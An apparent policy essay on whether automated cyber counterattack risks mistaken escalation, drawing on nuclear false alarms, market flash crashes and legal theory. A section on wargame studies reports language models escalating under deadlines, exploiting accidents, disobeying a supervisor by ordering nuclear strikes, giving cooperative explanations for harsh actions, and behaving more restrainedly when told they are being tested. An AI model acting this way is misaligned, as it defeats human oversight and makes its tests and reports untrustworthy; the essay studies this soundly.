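A display rule with a threshold of one missile might have triggered a launch in the first minutes, before the rocket's path was clear. The two-sensor rule gives less protection here than in the other cases because the rocket was real, and a satellite watching that area could have confirmed it. Better sensors would have proved that something had taken off, but not that Russia was under attack.

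American officers had faced a similar problem in March 1980, when Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one missile's possible track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had detected the launch correctly, but the officers had to work out where the missile was going.

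### Submarine B-59

The best-known nuclear close call of the Cuban missile crisis began with practice depth charges, not a computer. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped them to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, in temperatures of up to 45 degrees, and thought the explosions might be an attack. In Leys's account, the crew could fire the torpedo without permission from Moscow, and did not do so because one senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent.

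Much of this comes from recollections recorded decades later. They conflict on how close the captain came to firing, whether he had the authority, and whether he formally needed Arkhipov's agreement.

A rule based on the submarine's sensors might well have led it to fire, because the explosions were real and close, and every independent instrument on board would have confirmed them. Requiring a check for alternatives to force would have worked better, since the submarine could surface and eventually did.

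### What prevented a response

| Case | Display rule | Two-sensor rule | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Launch | Hold | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Launch | Hold | No detections; inconsistent numbers |
| 26 September 1983 | Launch, unless five missiles are too few | Hold | Small salvo; no confirmation; distrust of new satellites |
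| 25 January 1995 | Possible launch, if one missile is enough | Uncertain, because the rocket was real | The rocket's path |

Checking a warning against an independent sensor was the most useful safeguard, and it is also easy to automate. But it delays the response, because radars detect a missile minutes after a satellite does. An attacker could also try to destroy the radars first, so a programmer would have to decide whether a silent radar meant that there was no attack or that the attack had begun.

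Petrov's doubt about a small salvo is even easier to code. The system could, for instance, ignore any attack of fewer than 50 missiles, but an enemy who learned the threshold could then launch 49 missiles without triggering a response. Petrov could treat the salvo's small size as one of several reasons for doubt without committing himself to ignoring the next small salvo.

Programmers can also build advance notice of tests into software, but only if the notice arrives, as it did in March 1980 and probably did not in 1995. According to Podvig, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training program for a visiting party official in January 1978 without telling anyone. Its data, which showed a missile attack from China, reached the General Staff. Officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

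Political context is harder for an automated system to use. In 1979, calm relations gave officers a reason to doubt the alarm. In September 1983, relations were very bad, and a program that raised the probability of attack during a crisis would have treated Petrov's alarm as more credible. Petrov doubted it because he considered whether the reported attack made sense. A current language model could also assess this, but its reliability would be difficult to test.

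Some officers disregarded the procedure. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and Brown into a higher-level call. The officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom, who was on the line, had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

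A Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s provides a rough comparison between officers and automated rules. It sent about 30 missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that officers at all but one recognised the error and ignored the order. A program that obeyed any valid-looking order would have put every centre on alert. A program could demand confirmation first, but its designers would have to anticipate that a properly formatted order might be false. GAO warned in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that false launch signals could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

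These cases can make human judgment look more reliable than it is. On 6 June 1980, officers at SAC started the engines even though an identical fault had occurred three days earlier, and they kept the alert going for 13 minutes after a conference had established that there was no attack. Podvig's 2023 article concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because operators follow checklists based on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) examines more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over 40 countries and finds that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

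The people in these incidents did well mainly when they had independent data and a procedure that allowed them to wait. Adding a person who sees only the computer's conclusion would provide much less protection.

### Why the record gives no error rate

None of these five alarms led to a nuclear strike, but this would be weak evidence that the safeguards were reliable even if the five were a random sample. If each alarm had a 45 percent chance of causing a launch, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of them did, since 0.55^5 is roughly 0.05.

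The record of nuclear false alarms is subject to survivorship bias. If one of the alarms had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no historians to compare it with the others. Survivors will find a record without catastrophic failures whether the true risk was large or small. Collecting more near misses does not remove this bias.

The list is biased in other ways too. Governments keep many incidents secret, which makes the record look too safe. Writers also prefer dramatic cases, and Podvig's work on the 1983 and 1995 incidents suggests that some of these were less dangerous than commonly believed. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

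Smaller failures are more informative because people survive them and can count them. Some forces reacted each time American screens showed a sustained false attack. Fighters took off in November 1979, and bombers started their engines twice in June 1980. Three cases are too few to calculate a precise rate, but they suggest that false alarms readily trigger actions that require little approval. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

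### Perimeter and partial delegation

The Soviet Union delegated part of the decision to retaliate to a system called Perimeter, which dates from the 1980s. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give an order. Perimeter used rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missiles in their silos.

According to Podvig, the leadership would first issue the preliminary command to a reserve command post. The post could then order a launch, but only if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost both the political leadership and the General Staff's main command post.

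According to Podvig, documents show that Perimeter never operated in a fully automatic mode, although Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic. Soviet planners discussed an automatic mode, which they might have switched on in a crisis after warning the enemy, but the documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership. Someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation, but nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

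Perimeter is therefore a precedent for deciding in advance when others may use force, but not for letting software make the final decision. It also waited for explosions, so it did not need to judge whether an attack was imminent. Arguably it made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who expect retaliation to happen without them have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system relied on so few people and so much automation, according to the National Security Archive.

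Since then, several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the following month an American defence law stated that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out such a decision. None of these texts binds Russia or provides a way to check compliance. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons when it receives "reliable data" about a missile attack, which could mean launching before anything explodes. Podvig thinks Russia may have chosen the wording mainly to make attackers uncertain.

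A promise to keep AI out of nuclear decisions may not cover the data behind them. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that AI "should not be in the loop" for these decisions. Officers in 1980 already depended on what computers showed them, however. An AI system that summarised sensor data could mislead a president without making any decision. The 2022 American wording is broader because it includes actions that inform the president, but it does not specify what the human must be able to check.

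### How far the cases apply to cyber defence

The stakes are the most obvious difference. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, while a mistaken ten-minute shutdown of a server might do no lasting harm. A government could therefore reasonably accept more errors from an automated response system than from nuclear forces. For the same reason, it would probably spend less on sensors, training and review.

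Missiles are also easier to confirm than cyber operations. They give off heat, reflect radar and follow a path that can often be traced back to the country that launched them. A cyber operation may leave no physical trace until it does damage. In the grid case, state A could check the current at the substations to confirm that an attack was happening, much as the two-sensor rule does for missiles, but it has no similar way to confirm who the attacker is.

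The volume of alarms makes human review harder. In 1979 NORAD and the other posts held 1,622 missile display conferences, or between four and five a day, and officers could discuss each one. In the earlier base-rate example, nearly three false alarms a day remained after software had filtered millions of alerts. People can manage three a day if they have half an hour for each, but much less easily if they have only 90 seconds.

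The time needed to judge an alarm also weakens the comparison. In November 1979, officers noticed the first anomalies within a minute but took almost six minutes to reach a conclusion. Petrov took nearly five. On day 30 of the grid case, an operator might have time to suspect a false alarm but not to confirm it.

Deliberate deception is also a greater danger in cyberspace. All the nuclear false alarms described here were accidents, but Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might introduce false data to confuse the command posts before a real attack. An attacker could also use false data to trigger a counterattack by an automated response system, and could practise on a copy of the software if it stole one.

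Passive defence is the difference from nuclear early warning that most favours restraint. In 1979 no passive defence could stop an incoming missile, so a true alarm would have left "no choice of means". State A usually has a choice, and if passive defence works, it can investigate for as long as it likes. The nearest nuclear equivalent was the Soviet decision to rely on weapons that could survive an attack, which reduced the pressure to act on a warning. For a power company, the equivalent would be substations that engineers can run by hand and hospitals with working generators.

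## Whether delegation makes escalation by mistake more likely

Officers in the nuclear false alarms usually had a few minutes to doubt what their screens showed. Critics of automated counterattack fear that software would take those minutes away, so that a conflict could begin or widen because one side's system acted on a false signal. Their argument has five premises:

1. An automated response system will misjudge some attacks.
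2. Its speed removes the time in which people could catch the error.
3. Opposing systems react to each other, so one error leads to more.
4. Rivals or third parties can provoke a system deliberately.
5. The state that suffers a mistaken counterattack thinks it was intended, and answers it.

The conclusion is that states that delegate counterattack decisions to software will have more conflicts by mistake than states that leave those decisions to people. Showing that software makes mistakes does not establish this, because people make mistakes too.

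### Mistakes by people and by software

The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 mostly because of human error. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A crew member picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft at the airport, and matched it to the airliner. Others then reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's computer had not recorded a descent. US Navy investigators suspected that stress had led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

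The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were closer to a software failure. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A third battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. Leys quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board also noted that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to hit one eventually.

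These cases suggest that software errors spread more easily than human errors, though they do not show that either people or software are generally more accurate. The Vincennes crew's mistake was confined to one ship, and the crew of a second ship disagreed. The Patriot batteries shared a design, and they misidentified friendly aircraft three times in less than two weeks.

The Tornado case is also good evidence that speed matters. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It thought that if they had waited a little longer, the system would probably have corrected its classification of the aircraft as the flight path changed.

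Whether delegation makes mistaken escalation more likely depends on how many false alarms people would catch. Suppose ten false alarms a year reach an operator who catches 95 percent of them, which leaves one mistaken counterattack every two years. Software that raised a fifth as many false alarms but acted on all of them would launch two mistaken counterattacks a year, four times as many as the operator. To match the operator, it would have to raise a twentieth as many. But an operator with only 90 seconds to decide may catch just half of the false alarms. That would mean five mistaken counterattacks a year, so software that launched two would be safer.

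The premise about speed is therefore true only where people would have had the time and the independent data to notice the error. An overseer who approves whatever the screen recommends would not catch it. However, a government can often give people more time by isolating the threatened machines, which removes the deadline. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warns that competitive pressure may make governments feel they have to hand control to machines anyway, and that people could then lose control of how a war escalates and ends.

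### Systems that react to each other

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) quotes a New York Times scenario in which Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet at the border. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots have fired on the soldiers, leaving a dozen dead or injured. Leys (2020) knew of no real exchange of this kind between weapons, and the usual evidence for such escalation comes from markets.

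On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then largely recovered. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent on the day. American regulators traced the start of the fall to a fund selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an algorithm. The algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's software then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

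Some economists dispute how much the fund's algorithm mattered, but the feedback among the programs is well documented. It could occur without any program malfunctioning, because each one followed a rule that would have been harmless if the others had behaved differently.

Leys also cites a smaller case from 2011, in which two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same textbook about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it reached $23.7 million before anyone noticed.

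The same condition applies to two automated response systems. Suppose each responds to an attack with as much harm as it measures, but its measurements are 10 percent too high. One full round, in which each system responds once, multiplies the harm by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. After ten rounds the harm is nearly seven times as large, even though each response equals the harm the system measured. If each system instead responded with 80 percent of the harm it measured, the same errors would leave the harm at about 8 percent of its original level after ten rounds. Real cyber operations can't be reduced to a single number, but the example shows that a rule of equal retaliation can be unstable.

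In the grid case, suppose the server in state C belongs to that state's government, and state C also has an automated response system. At second 15, state A's system disables the server. At second 17, state C's system traces the shutdown to a computer in state A's grid control centre and disables it. That computer was monitoring the substations, so state A's system no longer has data from them. It classifies the original attack as succeeding and searches for another target in state C. Neither government has heard of the incident yet, and state B, if it was responsible, has done nothing since sending the command.

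Most differences between markets and cyber conflict make the cyber case worse. An exchange receives every order and can stop all trading at once. American stock exchanges share a regulator, which introduced new trading pauses within weeks of the crash. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the harm a blackout has caused. Low prices attract buyers, who help end a crash, but damage to a country's networks attracts nobody who would reverse it.

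States do have one advantage, though, which is that a government can install its own circuit breaker without a regulator's permission. It could limit its system to one counterattack, after which the system would only defend its own network until an official reset it. The other side's system might still strike once more, but there would then be no further counterattack for it to respond to. The premise about interaction is therefore a strong objection to systems that are allowed to keep counterattacking, but a much weaker one to a system that may counterattack only once.

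### Provoked strikes and misread ones

Leys illustrates provocation with the Israeli Harpy, a drone that dives into enemy radars. Hamas has fired rockets from civilian sites to draw return fire. It could instead put a targeting radar on the roof of a school, and a Harpy might then make the first attack of a new conflict. Deliberate provocation has also occurred in markets. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to "spoofing", which meant placing large orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders and their programs react. He was spoofing on the day of the flash crash, although researchers disagree about how much this contributed to it.

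Provocation is easy in cyberspace. Someone who wants states A and C to fight could rent a server in state C and send state A's system whatever pattern triggers it. People also fall for provocations, as the Hamas rockets show, but an officer who has been fooled once becomes suspicious, and her colleagues hear about it. A fixed rule responds the same way until somebody changes it, so a provoker who has found a signal that works can use it again, possibly against every state that bought the same product.

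The last premise, that the victim will think the strike was intended, is weaker than it looks. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It carried no explosives and killed nobody. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, although both countries have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars. Two days later India admitted the launch and blamed a technical malfunction.

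A government may also choose to treat an attack as a mistake. Leys points out that leaders who want to avoid a war can use a glitch as an excuse for not retaliating. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had done it by mistake. He then called off planned air strikes, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyber operation against Iran instead. Automation could make such excuses more believable because people know that software fails.

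In both of these cases, however, leaders had time to decide what to believe. If state C's system responds within two seconds, no one in state C has time to consider whether state A made a mistake. A state whose software attacks the same neighbour three times will also struggle to persuade that neighbour that the third strike was a glitch, and a state planning a real attack could falsely claim a glitch as cover.

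### Wargames and simulated crises

Researchers lack real exchanges between automated systems to study, so they have run wargames and simulations. RAND published one of the first in 2020, in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to allow. They put systems into more autonomous modes to show resolve, and the systems' speed then led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

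RAND's wargame is useful evidence of how delegation could lead to escalation by mistake. If a government shows resolve by giving up control, its systems will be most autonomous during a crisis, when mistakes do the most harm. But RAND based its conclusions on a single game and did not compare it with a matching game that left out the autonomous systems, so the results cannot show how often such escalation would happen or how much of it autonomy caused.

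Later studies let language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models from 2023 each ran a world of eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. One of the three starting scenarios was a cyberattack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models showed statistically significant initial escalation, and most had rare outbursts of violence or nuclear use, though peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. The 2026 paper also describes later experiments in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by ordering nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this. The 2023 models are now of historical interest only, so the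 newer experiments matter more.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

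One model, GPT-5.2, escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale of actions where the maximum, 1,000, meant all-out nuclear war. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models and won six of its eight games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one time frame may be aggressive in another. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

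Payne also built accidents into the game. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more violent one. An accident happened in 86 percent of the games. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident, and some models tried to take advantage of this. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened "a 'madman' window" because its rival might now think it unpredictable. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

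No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. But the rules of the game encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a player that made concessions was likely to lose. Real crises do not usually reward escalation so reliably.

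*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), avoids that problem by using single questions. Eight models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The prompts came from 151 scenarios. In the 76 that concerned escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

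The models' inconsistency matters more for automated response. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when the acting country was North Korea, compared with about 10 percent when it was the United States. They caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

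### Models compared with people

The studies above do not show whether people would have done better. Payne describes an earlier study that gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. A new autonomous weapon in the Taiwan Strait misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to recommend a response. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their answers.

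Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with graduate students in four training exercises, three on geopolitics and one on a wildfire. Each model picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students also escalated, and fell around the middle of the range. The models' explanations mostly stressed cooperation and stability even as their actions became harsher, which is a reason not to rely on a system's written explanations when checking it for escalation. Students in a classroom exercise are a weak stand-in for experienced officials, so agreeing with them does not prove good judgement.

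Another weakness of testing is that models can answer differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, Chupilkin added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop for every model. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but the number of civilian victims became the most important for 12 when it was added.

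The sentence was unusually blunt, and Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But a government that tested its system in an obvious exercise might find it more restrained than it would be in a real attack.

### From a simulated president to a network defender

In most of these simulations, a model acts as a head of government. An automated response system would have far fewer options, perhaps blocking traffic, isolating machines and disabling one server. It could not threaten nuclear war, and it would have no reputation to protect or territory to win. The studies' escalation rates are therefore almost no help in estimating how often such a system would counterattack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended Rivera and colleagues' design to legal risk and used scenarios closer to likely future conflicts, but its models still acted on behalf of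 nations.

Most of the findings do not apply to a system that follows fixed rules, because it gives the same answer to the same input and does not react to how someone words a deadline. Its risks are those of the flash crash, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another's trades.

The findings apply best when a language model chooses the response. Inconsistent answers would also be a serious fault in a model defending a network, since officials could not predict from a test what it would do. Every use of a counterattack would also involve a deadline, the condition that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. A model that had to judge whether a foreign shutdown was deliberate would face the same problem as the players in Payne's accidents. These are reasons to test the actual system, with its real tools and limits, on the same attack many times and with different countdowns. Testers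 can use simulations of presidents to decide which faults to look for, but not to estimate how common those faults will be.

### Why cyber operations seldom escalate

The record of real cyber operations supports the opposing case. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, counted operations between hostile states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had used them against each other, and most of the operations were minor. Even Stuxnet did not lead Iran to start a war.

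Public attitudes may be part of the reason. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) gave Americans descriptions of attacks that did similar harm by different means. Respondents were considerably less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even if they thought it just as serious. If officials share this reluctance, mistakenly shutting down a server is much less likely to start a war than mistakenly firing a missile.

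These findings weaken the argument considerably, but they concern people deciding whether to respond. Governments often took weeks to identify an attacker and could then choose to do nothing. That pause may be one reason so few cyber operations escalated, and an automated counterattack removes it. The record also contains few operations that did physical damage, so it is weak evidence about the most dangerous counterattacks. And survey respondents can be reluctant to retaliate, whereas a program will hold back only if somebody writes that restraint into its rules.

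Machines also lack fear and fatigue, which contributed to the Vincennes disaster and nearly led the crew of submarine B-59 to fire. Phillips (2021) argues in *The Automation of Authority* that an impartial AI may be more likely than people to notice and pursue alternatives to fighting. He is replying to the philosopher Heather Roff, who thinks autonomous weapons would breed resentment and an arms race. Phillips expects close oversight to limit abuses, because the states that can build such weapons are mostly large, stable democracies. That premise was already doubtful in 2021, since China and Russia were building them too.

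His point about alternatives is better, since software has time to try several forms of passive defence. But fear can also restrain people. Payne suggests that the reluctance to use nuclear weapons since 1945 may depend partly on horror at what they do, and a model may lack that horror. The absence of fear therefore helps most in reading the data correctly, and its effect on the decision to strike is much less certain.

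Fast containment is the best argument for automation. If state A's system isolates the substations by second 15 and the lights stay on, the public has no blackout to be angry about. Ministers have less reason to strike back and more time to find out who was responsible. But containment does not always prevent retaliation. In May 2019 Israel said it had stopped a Hamas cyberattack and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. The two sides were already exchanging heavy fire that weekend, so the case is better evidence of the limits of containment in war than in peacetime.

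Like the speed of attacks, this is a reason to automate passive defence rather than counterattack.

### Rules for weapons in a crisis

Leys accepts most of the dangers described here and adds that a weapon cut off from its commanders may not receive word that a war has ended. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because news of the peace treaty signed two weeks earlier had not reached them. An autonomous torpedo launcher that had lost contact could likewise sink a ship after a ceasefire. Yet Leys concludes that autonomous weapons could prevent unintended escalation and improve compliance with the law if they followed the right rules, and he proposes three on when they may fire.

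A swarm of autonomous weapons should not shoot back until after the first strike, unless human life is at risk. If a missile is about to destroy 5 to 10 percent of a swarm of drones, the swarm may take evasive action but may not shoot until the missile has exploded. The loss is acceptable because no one dies, whereas a human pilot could hardly follow such a rule. The loss also proves that the attack was real.

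The idea also applies to some cyberattacks. If the malware in the grid case opened breakers one substation at a time, state A's system could wait for the first breakers to open before acting abroad. One district would lose power, but state A would know that the alarm was genuine. The rule does not help if all the breakers open together, and Leys's own exception would apply if a blackout threatened patients on ventilators. Waiting also confirms only that an attack is happening, not who launched it, so state A could still strike the wrong country.

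Second, commanders should have a simple, robust channel, such as very low frequency radio, for telling a weapon whether hostilities are under way. In peacetime the weapon could then fire only if the Caroline standard allowed it. With a cyber system, however, isolating a network may also cut the system off from the officials who would tell it to stop. State A would need a separate line to the system, which an attacker could try to use too.

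Third, a weapon that loses contact should return to a defensive setting after a fixed period, such as 72 hours, unless its commanders confirm that the fighting continues. Leys admits that the weapon might then hold fire when it could lawfully shoot, but he prefers that error to shooting unlawfully. For an automated response system, the period would have to be far shorter, because two systems could exchange thousands of attacks in 72 hours. Permission to counterattack could expire after one use or a few minutes, whichever came first.

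Leys expects states to adopt such rules out of self-interest, since nobody wants an accidental war. RAND's game gives reason to doubt this, because its players made their systems more autonomous to look determined. A state with that aim may not want its rival to know that its weapons will wait.

### Where the argument holds

The argument fails for passive defence, because the harm from a system's mistake stays within the state that runs it. An attacker might even trick state A's system into isolating state A's own substations, which could do serious harm, but no other state would have suffered anything it needed to respond to.

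The argument is weak for gathering information abroad in calm periods, because states expect their rivals to spy on them. It is stronger in a crisis. On day 12 of the grid case, with troops massed on the border, state B could easily mistake an automatic trace through its military networks for attack preparations. A trace can also break something, as in the story of the Syrian router.

The argument holds for disruption abroad when the system may strike repeatedly, when the other side's system may respond without a human decision, or when the two states are already in a crisis. It also holds when the trace is likely to end in an uninvolved country, as in the grid case. A ten-minute shutdown in peacetime is much less risky if state A reports it at once and does not repeat it. The Indian missile case suggests that even a hostile neighbour may not retaliate for such a mistake.

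The argument holds even for a system that can act only once, if that action causes damage or injury abroad. State A could not undo the harm, and the victim state might have suffered an armed attack, which would give it a legal claim to use force in return. The reassuring record of cyber operations includes very few cases of this kind.

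## Legal judgement made in advance

Before any attack, people set all the safeguards that make an automated counterattack less dangerous, such as letting a system strike once and then only defend. Defenders of delegation base their best argument on this. They argue that officials make the legal judgement when they write the rule, and the software only detects that the rule's conditions hold.

Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, makes a version of this argument for weapons in general. She prefers to say that autonomous weapons "detect" targets, rather than the more common "select", because they fire only when their sensors match a target description in a stored library. People control the weapon when they program it and when they decide to switch it on. Kleczkowska concludes that these two decisions settle whether its use of force is legal, and that a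 person who watches it afterwards can hardly repair an earlier bad decision.

### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to an automated response system only if four claims are true. First, the legality of a strike must depend on whether the conditions for force hold at the moment of the strike, regardless of who checks them. Second, officials must be able to know beforehand that force is lawful whenever certain facts are present. Third, software must be able to detect those facts. Fourth, there must be no other fact that could make the strike unlawful.

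The first claim is the threat reading of Webster's phrase, which has the better support. The second and third are plausible for a few well-understood attacks. The last is easy to overlook and causes most of the problems. Suppose state A's rule is to disable the server in state C if the malware has received its command and isolation has failed. That rule may usually be sound. But if state C's engineers are already switching the server off, the strike is unnecessary even though both conditions hold. State A can add an exception for that case, and another for tests by its own engineers, but it can never know that the list of exceptions is complete.

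Kleczkowska accepts much of this. She writes that designers would have to predict every scenario to be sure of meeting the requirements of necessity and proportionality, and that both depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack. She concludes that autonomous weapons can reliably comply only in programmed scenarios, and that proper compliance may sometimes require human experience and morality. But she also claims that human involvement during the operation does not decide legality. The two positions are consistent only if the weapon does nothing outside the programmed scenarios.

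That suggests designing a system to act abroad only when an event exactly matches a situation on a short list, and to pass everything else to a person. A classifier that scores every event from 0 to 1 works differently, because it also scores events unlike any its designers considered.

### Facts that change after activation

Some of the facts the rule relies on are political and can change while the system is running. Suppose there are five such facts, including that state B still refuses to talk, that state C has not offered help and that the Security Council has not acted. If each has a 1 percent chance of changing each day, independently of the others, the chance that all five still hold is about 95 percent after one day and 22 percent after 30 days (0.99^150). The rule will look as sound as it did when the minister signed it, so the legal judgement has to include an expiry date.

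Learning systems cause a different problem. "Detect" is a fair word for matching a radar signal against a library of missiles. It is less accurate for a classifier that has learned from examples what a hostile command looks like, because no official has read the resulting rule. Officials who approve such a system rely on its test results. That may be enough if the system stays the same, but Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, notes that some systems keep learning after deployment. The system that strikes may then differ from the one the minister approved.

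A government can prevent this by freezing the model and its stored memory, and by requiring new tests and a new signature for every update, but a frozen system will miss some new methods of attack. Even a frozen language model can do things that nobody approved. If it is told to stop the server, it may choose its own method, and it is then selecting in the sense Kleczkowska wanted to avoid. Restricting it to a short list of tested actions would remove most of that freedom.

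### Orders to soldiers and guns on ships

Armed forces have long made legal judgements in advance. Standing rules of engagement set out when commanders may fire without asking permission. The American rules, for example, let a unit defend itself against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. Few lawyers think such an order makes a sailor's shot unlawful, but the sailor must still decide on the spot whether an approaching boat is attacking or lost. With an automated response system, either a programmer has defined hostile intent beforehand or a model determines what counts as hostile intent, so standing orders to people are a weak precedent for both.

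Ship and missile defences are a closer precedent. The American Phalanx gun detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them at close range, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets aimed at towns. Kleczkowska counts both among fully autonomous weapons and calls the legality of missile interceptors "indisputable" because they react to an attack under way and are not built to strike first. If states accept these weapons, rejecting software that responds to a cyberattack just as quickly may seem inconsistent.

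The comparison with missile defence fails because the two systems hit different kinds of target. A missile in flight is only a weapon, but a server used in an attack may also hold a hospital's records. The defender can shoot the missile down without knowing who fired it, usually over its own territory or at sea. In the last few seconds, no milder response is likely to work. A hit also ends the danger from that missile, while disabling a server may have no effect on malware that has already received its command.

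In the grid case, the function that deletes the malware is the nearest equivalent of Phalanx. A counterattack would be equivalent to a gun that automatically shelled whichever country it identified as the missile's source, and precedent for such a gun would be much harder to find.

Interception can also go wrong. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri fired a cloud of decoy foil nearby. The gun shot at the foil and hit the Missouri. Nobody died, and the two ships were on the same side. A system that strikes foreign networks will sometimes mistakenly hit networks in countries that are less willing to excuse the error.

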